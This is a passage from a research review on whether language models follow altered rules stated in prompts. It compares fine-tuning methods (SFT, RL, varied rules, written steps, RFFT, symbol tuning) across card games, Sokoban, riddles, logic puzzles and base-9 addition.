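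A long program also gives a model many chances to make an ordinary mistake. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore asked models only to decide whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, to name the rule it breaks. In the swapped version, `/` means multiplication and `*` means division, so `i / 0` is harmless and `i * 0` is a division by zero.

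Marinov and colleagues tested open models built for coding and reasoning, some both with and without chain-of-thought prompts. They report that the models still relied on what they had learned in training and did especially poorly with altered meanings. Accuracy also fell as programs became more complex. Having to write out a long record of the program's execution therefore can't fully explain the earlier failures. This evidence is recent (September 2026), but it doesn't show how the strongest commercial reasoning models would do, because the study tested open models.

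### More steps or stronger habits?

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the influence of a familiar problem on a model does not depend on long reasoning. The study took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, three days after he arrived.

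Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the altered riddles literally, so at least one model from early 2026 mostly avoided the failure.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that habit affects the answers, but it does not show whether reasoning training strengthens the habit. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation. As with the infertile rabbits, the alteration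 changes a fact in a familiar story rather than a rule.

Seeing the right answer in training does not always help either. In the policy questions that He used, how often a finding had been cited made no significant difference to accuracy. Models answered the question about daycare fines correctly only 39% of the time, although the study behind it is among the most cited in behavioral economics. The habit therefore involves more than recalling a particular text, since a general expectation, such as that fines discourage lateness, can also outweigh a published result.

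The two explanations for the mixed results are compatible. Extra steps help most when a model uses the stated rule but has trouble carrying it out, as with o1's rare ciphers. Habits matter more when the prompt closely resembles a famous problem and the change makes that problem easier. A base-9 sum such as 57 + 36 falls between these cases because it looks like ordinary addition, but the altered rule does not shorten the work. o1-mini's perfect score on different number bases suggests that reasoning models can handle such tasks, but the ordinary GPT-4o did equally well.

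The evidence that reasoning training strengthens habits is weaker than the evidence that habits exist. The evidence for strengthening comes mainly from large drops in the scores of two Qwen3 models and one Claude model, all from 2025, on a set with faulty answer keys. A better test would use a single model with a switchable reasoning mode and harder base-9 sums that the model does not always get right. The researcher would vary the limit on reasoning and count base-10 answers separately from other errors. If longer reasoning strengthened the habit, base-10 answers would become more common as the limit rose. If it mainly gave the model more chances to apply the rule, both kinds of error would become rarer. Repeating the test in bases 7 and 11 would show whether the answers change with the stated base.

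## Does fine-tuning on altered rules teach a model to read the rule?

The most direct way to make a model use an altered rule is to train it on problems that state the rule, with correct answers. But if every training problem states the same rule, the model can answer them without reading it. The main experiments on this question used rules stated in words, and compared SFT with RL and training on a single rule with training on varied rules.

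### One rule in training, another in the test

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, under one stated rule and tested it under another. They first trained it with SFT, then continued training copies of the resulting model with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

In the card game, J, Q and K counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model followed directions through real city streets. It had to give each turn as a compass direction, such as "north", in training and as a relative direction, such as "left" or "slightly right", in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table gives the percentage of hands solved or of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rule.

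| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT lowered every score and RL raised every score, which is why the paper is titled *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The losses from SFT in navigation were very large, but the gains from RL in the card game were only 3 to 4 percentage points. Those gains also depend on retries. The model had up to five attempts at each hand, received an error message after each failure, and needed only one success. In a separate comparison, RL with a single attempt per hand raised success under the new rule by 0.48 points, while RL with ten attempts raised it by 5.99.

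The model had learned to answer with compass directions, as one printed navigation failure shows. The directions tell it to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt allows only relative directions, but the model answers "northwest". The sentence contains the correct word under either rule, so the model needs the rule only to choose which word to copy, which may be why the text version starts from such a high score. The score of 1.3% is consistent with a model that merely kept its compass directions. Moving forward is the same action under both rules, but the printed routes all begin with a turn and a route ends after repeated failure, so such a model would rarely get as far as a forward move.

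Chu and colleagues tested whether the training data was at fault by repeating SFT on messier examples, whose prompts included earlier wrong answers and the resulting error messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself causes memorisation. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites this result as evidence that the data was not at fault. But these examples varied the attempted solutions and apparently not the card values, so a model could still fit them without reading the rule.

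### Training on a frozen prompt

Lin and colleagues proposed that this lack of variation caused the problem. Their *frozen-prompt hypothesis* is that SFT teaches a model to respond to the parts of the prompt that change, such as the cards, and to ignore the parts that never change, such as the card values.

A model fine-tuned on a single altered rule can fit the training answers without reading the rule, because the training objective never scores it under any other rule. If the rule varies between examples, a model that ignores it cannot fit all the answers. The same reasoning applies to the average reward in RL. If RL on a single rule preserves a model's ability to use other rules, the cause must be something other than the objective, such as how much the training changes the model.

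Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis with text versions of the card game and Sokoban on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After SFT on answers alone, with face cards always worth 10, Llama solved 71% of hands under that rule but none when the prompt set the value to 5. In the mismatch test, where the prompt set the value to 5 but the scoring used 10, it solved 68%, so it had kept playing by the old rule almost as well as before. In Sokoban, both models scored at least 0.90 on the mismatch test and zero on every set of new commands.

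Early in training, most of the models' answers were valid, meaning that they used the stated card values or commands, but the share of valid answers then fell rapidly. Success under the new rules usually rose briefly before falling to almost nothing. So in these runs the models could already read the rule to some extent, and SFT on a single rule taught them to stop reading it.

Qwen was an exception in the card game. It scored only 1% on the mismatch test and its validity stayed moderate, so it had not switched completely to the old value. The frozen-prompt hypothesis explains why a model can stop reading the rule, but it does not predict how quickly a given model will do so.

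If the ability is present at the start, training that changes the model less should preserve more of it. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for moving the weights from their original values. With a weak penalty, Llama solved 17% of hands at a value of 5 and 25% at a value of 7, compared with none at either value without the penalty. Its mismatch score fell from 0.68 to zero, but its success under the trained rule also fell, from 71% to 56%.

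In Sokoban, a different penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities, at its strongest setting, raised Llama's success with one set of new symbols from zero to 77%. The results for Qwen with this penalty are less reliable. Two rows of the published Sokoban results for Qwen have exactly the same numbers as Llama's, so one pair was probably copied by mistake.

### Varying the rule, writing out the steps, or both

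Varying the rule in training was a more effective remedy. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. For the card game, they used several sets of face-card values between 7 and 10.

The researchers also tried SFT on step-by-step solutions. To produce these, they trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RL, sampled 16 responses to each problem, and kept the correct ones. The original models earned too little reward to learn from, so the RL runs in the comparison started from models that had already had ten training steps of SFT on these solutions, or about 1,280 examples.

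The first table gives success rates in the card game, with Qwen before the slash and Llama after it. In the column for 14 to 19, the trained face-card rule still applies, but at least one number is in that range.

| Training | Trained rule (10) | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 12 | A number from 14 to 19 | Mismatch test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, answers only | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.68 |
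| Varied rules, answers only | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 |
| One rule, written steps | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0 / 0 |
| Varied rules, written steps | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0 / 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.05 / 0 |

The second table shows the Sokoban results. The new commands are either the numbers 1 to 4 or a mixture of symbols (\*, &, 1 and M). The two-box puzzles use the same commands as the one-box puzzles used in training, but are harder.

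| Training | Trained commands | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Two boxes | Mismatch test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, answers only | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Varied rules, answers only | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.33 / 0.18 | 0 / 0 |
| One rule, written steps | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.03 / 0.32 |
| Varied rules, written steps | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0 / 0 |
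| RL after brief SFT | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 |

The clearest evidence of rule following comes from Sokoban. Training on varied commands raised success with new commands from zero to at least 84%, without written steps. Memorising a variant can't explain this, because the command words changed with every training example and the test used symbols instead. The card game also provides some good evidence. No face card was worth less than 7 in training, so a model that had memorised a few values for a king could not have solved 64% of hands when a king was worth 5.

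Training on written steps gave better results in the card game than in Sokoban. In the card game, both models trained this way on a single rule solved at least 90% of hands when face cards counted as 5. In Sokoban, results were poor with the mixed symbols. With the numbered commands, Llama solved 43% of puzzles when the scoring accepted numbers and 32% when it accepted only the old words, so it seems to have used each vocabulary part of the time.

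The difference may come from where the rule enters the written solution. In the card game, the steps probably begin by converting each card to a number, which the model can copy from the prompt. The rest is arithmetic that doesn't mention face cards. In Sokoban, the model can work out the move in ordinary words, such as "the box is above me, so I should go up". It then needs the altered rule only for the last word, where the command it learned in training is also the natural one to write.

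### Why a king worth 12 is harder than a king worth 5

After fine-tuning on varied rules and answers alone, Llama solved 64% of hands when face cards counted as 5 but only 10% when they counted as 12. Qwen's similar results, described earlier, indicated that unfamiliar numbers can cause such a drop even if the model reads the rule correctly. Llama solved only 4% of hands with a number from 14 to 19, although those numbers need no conversion.

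The small size of the game makes this easier to understand. If every card is worth between 1 and 10, the number of different combinations of four values, ignoring order, is

$$\binom{10 + 4 - 1}{4} = 715.$$

The original training set had 10,000 solved hands, or about 14 for each combination of four values, so the model had probably seen most combinations at least once. If a king counts as 5, the hand ace, 3, king, 6 has the same values as ace, 3, 5, 6, and a model that reads the king's value can recall a formula it learned for those numbers. If a king counts as 12, the model has to find a new formula, such as 12 × (6 − 3 − 1), because no combination in training included a 12.

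Written steps let the model test formulas instead of having to produce the right one in one attempt. For example, it can calculate 12 + 6 + 3 + 1, get 22, and try another formula. Training on written solutions teaches this search, which also works for unfamiliar numbers. This training raised Llama's success to 83% when face cards counted as 12 and to 80% with numbers from 14 to 19. The similar gains suggest that written steps close the gap mainly by improving the search for a formula. Lin and colleagues plot validity only for a value of 5 in the card game, so they don't directly report how often the models read a 12 correctly.

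On the rule from Chu and colleagues' study, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, training on varied rules with answers alone raised success only from 0.06 to 0.07 for Qwen and from 0.00 to 0.06 for Llama. This limits Lin and colleagues' claim that varied rules resolve the failures reported in that study. The collapse on the mismatch test shows that Llama had stopped using the old values, so the variety did change what the model read, but it did not enable the model to solve the hands. Adding written steps raised success on the face-card rule to 0.89 for both models.

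### How far do these results reach?

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters are a narrow basis for a general claim. Some of the test rules are also closer to the training rules than they appear. The card value of 7 discussed earlier is one example, and Sokoban provides another. Its test symbols are new, but the training format and all three test rules list the directions in the same order: up, down, left, right. A model could learn to write the first listed symbol to go up and the second to go down, without reading the prompt's definitions of the symbols. This shortcut would fail if the prompt listed the directions in a different order.

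The Sokoban tests also replace familiar words with symbols that have no directional meaning. They do not include a rule such as "up" means down, which would require the model to ignore the word's ordinary meaning. Thimmaiah and colleagues pose this harder problem by swapping operators. Success with arbitrary symbols shows that a model can learn a new mapping from the prompt, but not whether it would use one that contradicts a mapping it already knows.

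The scores may also be somewhat optimistic. For each method, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average over all the test columns except the mismatch test, so they used the altered rules both to choose each checkpoint and to test it. This is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 90%, but it could affect smaller differences, such as those between SFT and RL.

The comparison with RL is also flawed because the RL models had already learned from written solutions, and the RL runs seem to have used only the standard rules. The fairest comparison is therefore with SFT on written steps under one rule, which did slightly better than RL in the card game (0.91 versus 0.87 for Llama when face cards counted as 5). Much of RL's success on new rules may come from the written steps. No run combined RL with varied rules, so training on written steps under varied rules may have beaten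 RL because of the variety.

The Sokoban baseline for Llama is also weak, since the RL-trained model solved only 43% of puzzles under the commands it had trained on. The written solutions used for SFT came from a model that had learned the task through RL. The results therefore show that SFT on such solutions can match RL, but not that a researcher could have obtained equally good solutions without RL.

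### When does the model stop using the new rule?

The brief rise before the collapse could mean that SFT simply goes on too long. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated Chu and colleagues' experiments and tested checkpoints throughout training. They used the same Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B, and added a third task on matrix ranks and determinants.

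At the end of training, the RL models did much better than the SFT models under changed conditions, as in the original study. But in each case an earlier SFT checkpoint had done better than the final RL model. In the most detailed run, with Llama on the card game, the model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its success with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 kept rising until about checkpoint 140 and then declined. Its performance on the trained rule continued to improve over the same period, so the usual signs of overfitting would not have given a researcher reason to stop training.

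RL then recovered part of what SFT had lost, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the trained rule. RL learns from differences in reward between answers, so it learns little when nearly all of them fail or nearly all succeed. This is consistent with Chu and colleagues' findings that every RL run failed without prior SFT and that RL could not rescue a navigation model that had already had far too much SFT.

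Jin and colleagues also suggest why RL helps. A hand often has several solutions, but SFT rewards only the one in the training data. If the reference answer is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1, SFT lowers the probability of 3 × 10 − 6 ÷ 1 as well as wrong answers. RL rewards any formula that equals 24, so it is less likely to tie the model to particular training answers.

They describe the decline as forgetting, but the new rule also introduces numbers above 10, so a falling score could mean either that the model reads a king as 10 again or that it has become worse at arithmetic with 11, 12 and 13. They report no mismatch test that would separate the two explanations. Lin and colleagues measured falling validity with a value of 5, which involves no new numbers, and this supports the first explanation.

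Stopping early is also of limited practical use. Jin and colleagues had to test the model on the altered rule to find the best checkpoint. A researcher who has problems with altered rules could include some in the training data, as Lin and colleagues did.

### Puzzles in which knights lie

A model can learn a general skill from fine-tuning and still ignore a changed rule. The best example is *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024). They used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each group size from two to eight people, using either answers alone or written steps. They then made small changes to the puzzles and measured how often the models still solved them.

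Their *memorization score* is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after a change:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{still solved after the change}}{\text{total}}.$$

If a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 30 of them after the change, its memorization score is 0.6. Most of the changes replaced a name or one person's statement and left the rules alone. One change altered the rules, stating that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth. The fine-tuned models solved almost none of these puzzles. On training puzzles, Llama's memorization score for this change was about 0.8.

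If Ann says, "Ben is a knave", and Ben says, "Ann and I are the same kind", then Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave under the usual rule. Under the reversed rule, where knaves tell the truth, both are knaves and both statements are true.

A puzzle can never have the same solution under both rules. Any proposed solution makes each person's statement true or false. If the statement is true, the speaker must be a knight under the usual rule and a knave under the reversed rule, and if it is false, the roles are swapped. A model that reasons perfectly but keeps the usual roles will therefore be wrong on every reversed puzzle. Random guessing would solve an eighth of three-person puzzles, so near-zero accuracy on small puzzles suggests that the models kept using the usual roles rather than guessing at random.

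This also makes a high memorization score hard to interpret for this particular change. A model that could solve any new puzzle under the usual rule would score as high as one that had memorized each puzzle. There is good evidence that the models had at least partly learned to solve new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After GPT-4o-mini trained on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of puzzles with four or five people.

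Xie and colleagues also applied a simple classifier to the activity in Llama's middle layers after training the model on answers alone. The classifier could predict almost perfectly whether a statement about a puzzle was true, but it was much less accurate on the model before fine-tuning. The model had thus learned something useful about solving puzzles from answers without explanations, but this still did not make it use a new definition of "knight".

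Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the reversed roles because they associate knights with honesty. Fine-tuning would have reinforced this association, since the training puzzles used the usual roles. The reversed roles therefore conflict with both the model's original training text and its fine-tuning, whereas a king worth 5 in the card game conflicts mainly with the fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues did not train a model on puzzles with varied definitions, so it is unclear whether such training would work here as it did in Sokoban.

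Written steps helped less consistently on the puzzles than in the card game. They raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on new puzzles, but Llama learned poorly from them when trained on 1,000 examples or fewer. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's limited capacity.

### SFT against RL in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether SFT itself causes poor generalisation. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that poor generalisation after SFT may reflect unfavourable training conditions more than an inherent inability. However, most of the newer evidence on either side concerns transfer between subjects, such as from mathematics to science, rather than altered rules.

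Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL used eight generated responses per problem, whereas SFT normally used one correct response. With as many responses as RL had generated (about 138,000, including wrong ones), SFT did about as well as RL on the other tasks. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the responses came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model. As in the work on Sokoban and the card game, SFT caught up largely by training on an RL-trained model's output.

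Some of the original gap may also come from the form of the answers. Qwen scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after SFT on one response per problem from the larger model, compared with 9.2% before training and 45.7% after RL. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that many responses did not give an answer in the expected form, which is a different failure from poor reasoning.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes training models to predict their own behavior. For Llama-3.1-8B, all three training recipes that included SFT produced scores below the untrained model's, and all three that used only RL produced scores above it. The paper similarly attributes the failure to SFT's tendency to lock the model into a fixed form of response. More varied training data does not always fix this. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from −0.377 to −0.024, which was still below a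 trivial baseline.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that longer training improved generalisation, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found. They trained several models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. On several other kinds of task, performance first fell, then recovered, and eventually exceeded the original model's. SFT seemed to generalise poorly after one pass through the data but generalised well after eight. The two findings are compatible, because long solutions take longer to learn than short answers, and because a model loses no marks on a science benchmark for ignoring a changed rule.

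One of their training sets is similar to the card game: it contains long written solutions to Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on it improved general reasoning but slightly or substantially reduced performance on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether responses obey explicit instructions. The table gives percent accuracy before and after this training.

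| Model | MATH500 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 91.5 | 44.1 → 53.0 | 64.2 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 87.6 | 39.7 → 41.6 | 54.8 → 52.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 → 54.5 | 20.9 → 25.3 | 51.1 → 39.6 |

IFEval does not test altered rules, and the two smaller declines might not recur in another run. But Ren and colleagues also trained the same three models on mathematics problems with short solutions, and this raised all three IFEval scores. SFT therefore does not always lower IFEval scores, and better reasoning after fine-tuning is not evidence that a model follows its instructions more closely.

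## Can a model be trained to follow rule text in general?

Training on varied card values and commands made models use those parts of the prompt, but each model learned only one game. Researchers have also tried the more ambitious goal of training a model to carry out any rule in the prompt, including rules for new tasks. Most of this work tests whether a model can apply an ordinary rule to longer problems than it saw in training. Much less of it uses rules that contradict a default.

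### Leaving similar sums out of training

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, first tested whether a model that learns addition from examples learns the rule or relies on similar examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the roughly 10,000 sums, it got all the others right. When they instead trained it on more than 95% of the sums, leaving out a block of 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, it did well near the edges of the block but failed toward the middle, where the training data contained no similar sums.

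The researchers found the same kind of gap in four other tasks, including base-9 addition. In these experiments the prompt never states the rule, so the model has to infer it from the training examples.

Training the model to write out each column changed which sums it got wrong. It could then solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The tens column of 47 + 48 requires 4 + 4 + 1, and every sum with that step is in the missing block. The sum 42 + 43 needs only 4 + 4, which also occurs in the units column of many training sums. Writing out the steps therefore let the model combine steps it had seen, but it still failed on an unseen step.

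Larger models depended less on similar examples. After fine-tuning on base-9 sums with a large block left out, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 97.5% of the sums in that block, compared with almost 100% after training on a random selection. Llama-2-7B showed no clear gap in base 9 until the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The rule is the same in both notations, which suggests that the model's success with digits depended partly on what it had learned about them in earlier training.

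### Reciting a program line by line

Hu and colleagues developed *rule-following fine-tuning* (RFFT) to teach the rule directly. The prompt contains the rule, usually as a short Python program, and the training answers show each line, the steps of applying it, and the new values of the variables. The table shows a slightly shortened trace for 57 + 36. In Python, `pop()` takes the last item off a list, `total%10` is the remainder after division by 10, and `total//10` is the number of whole tens.

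| Stage | Line the model recites | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `result=[]`, `carry=0` | num1=[5,7], num2=[3,6] |
| Units | `digit1=num1.pop()` | digit1=7, num1=[5] |
| | `digit2=num2.pop()` | digit2=6, num2=[3] |
| | `total=digit1+digit2+carry` | 7+6+0=13 |
| | `result.insert(0,total%10)` | 13%10=3, result=[3] |
| | `carry=total//10` | 13//10=1 |
| Tens | The same five lines | 5+3+1=9, result=[9,3], carry=0 |
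| End | `return result` | [9,3] |

The training sums had one to five digits. With only 100 of them, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to solve more than 95% of 12-digit sums, over 40 percentage points more than after training on ordinary written steps. Training on ordinary steps still gave worse results with 5,000 examples. Llama-2-7B needed far more data, but then solved about 90% of nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% after training on ordinary steps. In the remaining errors, the models applied the right line incorrectly, for example by removing two digits from a list instead of one.

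The rule stated in these experiments is the default one, and the program is the same in every training example, so the model may not need to read the program. Hu and colleagues removed one part of the format at a time, and performance fell most when they removed the line-by-line recitation. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference and sometimes improved the results, as long as the training answers still recited it. The model could evidently learn the program from those answers and recite it from memory.

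This shows only that a model can succeed on longer sums without reading the program, not that a model trained with the program in its prompt ignores it. According to the frozen-prompt hypothesis of Lin and colleagues, fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore text such as a program that never changes.

Hu and colleagues also used RFFT to train GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 base-9 sums. The resulting model did much better on sums of 6 to 15 digits than models trained on answers alone or on ordinary steps. Base-9 addition is an altered rule, but again every training example used the same rule. The model may have memorised a procedure for base-9 addition, which would work for numbers of many lengths but fail in base 8.

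In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the rules without any fine-tuning. When they asked only for the sum of two three-digit numbers in base 9, it was right about 9% of the time. It performed well in base 9 when given five worked examples in the RFFT format, but examples with bare answers or ordinary steps helped much less than they had in base 10. In base 10, the RFFT format did worse than bare answers. Detailed rules may therefore help most when the model has no familiar method to use. But the base 9 prompts contained only base 9 examples, so the model could have copied their steps without using the program.

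### Training on many programs

Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), a team with the same lead author, extended the method to many tasks in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, under the name Meta-RFFT. They collected 88 tasks, mostly from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. One task is to add up the digits of a number repeatedly until a single digit remains. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 76 of the tasks, each with its own program, and kept the other 12 for testing.

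In the main experiment, the researchers then fine-tuned each model on one of the 12 test tasks, using problems of length 1 to 5, and tested it on lengths up to 30. For addition, the length is the number of digits. Models trained earlier on many tasks did better on long problems than models trained only on the test task. The larger model's accuracy fell very little even at length 30.

*Beyond Single-Task* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports that the larger model solved 95% of 30-digit sums after fine-tuning on sums of one to five digits. It reports 72% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and 32% for QwQ-32B. Both are general reasoning models that presumably had no special training on this addition format, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training on many programs.

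Fine-tuning on the test task also gives the model thousands of chances to memorise that task's program. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model a new program and one worked example in the prompt, with no further training. They had first added 100,000 synthetic examples to the model's training data, each with its own rule assembled from a set of 22 code fragments. The 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better than the original model on the LeetCode test tasks.

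This is a held-out rule test, and a model that had learned only one fixed program could not succeed on several new ones. Success is therefore good evidence that the model learned something general about carrying out programs. It's less clear how much of that success comes from reading the rule. Hu and colleagues found that many errors on long problems came from repeating a loop too few or too many times, and that training on many tasks made the number of repetitions more accurate. Part of the gain may come from better counting.

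The extra training also included longer problems, up to length 15, whereas the comparison models were trained only on lengths up to 5. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that training on longer problems in one task can help a model solve longer problems in a related task. Some of the benefit of Meta-RFFT could come from this kind of transfer, even if the model follows the program no more closely than before.

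The researchers also checked whether the model had only learned particular Python commands. For the digit-adding task, they replaced the program with a description in ordinary language. Training on many programs still helped at lengths from 12 to 30, so the benefit did not depend on those commands. But they tested only this one task, and they fine-tuned the models on it first. The description also gave the usual rule, so a model that already knew how to add digits would not have needed to override that knowledge.

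### Rules that contradict what the model knows

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, tested models on stated rules of the form "if A, then B". One ordinary rule in the benchmark is that a certain chain of family relationships makes one person another's uncle. They made rules counterfactual by replacing the conclusion with a random wrong answer, then counted that answer as correct. They tested seven models on four tasks, with either the relevant rule alone in the prompt or the relevant rule and two irrelevant ones.

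Accuracy was lower with the counterfactual rules in 45 of the 56 comparisons. When the prompt contained only the relevant rule, Mistral-7B's accuracy on everyday reasoning questions fell from 97% to 34%, and GPT-4-turbo's fell from 99% to 87%. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. When sorting harmful texts into categories, GPT-4o scored 8% with the counterfactual rule alone but 68% when the prompt also contained two irrelevant rules. The irrelevant rules should have made the task harder, so GPT-4o probably didn't score 8% simply because it couldn't apply the rule.

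Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on an artificial game with strings, in which the model had to pick the relevant rule from several and apply it. This improved its accuracy on all six tasks in the full benchmark, including gains of about 3 percentage points on family relationships and 4 on legal judgments. But the main results for the fine-tuned model are for ordinary rules, so they don't show whether the training helped with the counterfactual rules that had caused the large drops.

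*Symbol tuning* comes closer to testing this, although its rules are demonstrated rather than stated. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 text classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". The replacements were drawn from a pool of about 30,000 and varied between prompts, so the model had to infer their meaning from the examples.

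The researchers tested the models on other classification tasks, with labels that were not in the training data. They also tested flipped labels, which were not used in training either. With flipped labels, positive reviews in the examples are labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning for prompts with instructions, and the average change in percentage points with flipped labels.

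| Model | Usual labels | Arbitrary labels | Change with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | +26.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | +33.7 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | +34.0 |

The gains with flipped labels are large, but they start from very low scores. A model that classifies 90% of reviews correctly under the usual labels would score 10% on flipped labels if it ignored the examples and 90% if it followed them perfectly. A score of 50% would mean it gives the usual label as often as the flipped one. Wei and colleagues report that average accuracy after symbol tuning was not significantly better than guessing. On average, then, the models relied less on the usual labels but did not reliably adopt the flipped ones, though they scored well above chance on a few datasets.

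The original PaLM models could already follow flipped labels to some extent, but training them to follow instructions weakened this ability. Symbol tuning restored it to about its original level or slightly higher. Similarly, in the card game and Sokoban, fine-tuning on a single rule suppressed an ability that the models already had.

The smallest model lost 6.3 percentage points on the usual labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that symbol tuning may have overridden some of the model's prior knowledge. A model that has learned to treat labels as arbitrary may therefore be worse at using their ordinary meaning when the task requires it. The larger models did not have this problem.

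Symbol tuning used only text classification data, but it also improved accuracy on tasks such as removing the last item from a list, by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. This suggests that the models became generally better at inferring rules from examples. But the training prompts contained no instructions, so the models got no practice in applying rules stated in words.

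### Editing the program after training

A model that handles longer sums under the default rule may still fail to obey an altered one. The RFFT program makes this easy to test, because changing its two 10s to 9s turns it into a program for base-9 addition. A researcher could train a model on the original program, give it the edited one, and ask for 57 + 36. The trace would then help to show why an answer was wrong:

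| What the model does | Units column | Tens column | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the edited program | `total%9`: 13%9=4, carry 1 | `total%9`: 9%9=0, carry 1 | 104 |
| Recites the old program | `total%10`: 13%10=3, carry 1 | `total%10`: 9%10=9, carry 0 | 93 |
| Copies the edited lines but calculates as before | `total%9`: 13%9=3, carry 1 | `total%9`: 9%9=9, carry 0 | 93 |

The second model does not use the edited rule. The third copies the edited rule into its answer but then does the original calculation, so it gives the same wrong answer as the second.

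A stricter test would change only the first 10, so that the program writes down `total%9` but still computes the carry as `total//10`. For 57 + 36, the program would return the digits 0 and 4. This is not ordinary addition in any base, so a model could not get the answer by recalling how to add in base 9.

Neither the RFFT study nor the Meta-RFFT study seems to include a mismatch test of this kind. Hu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5-turbo on base-10 addition and another on base-9 addition, so they could have run a version of it by giving each copy the other's program.

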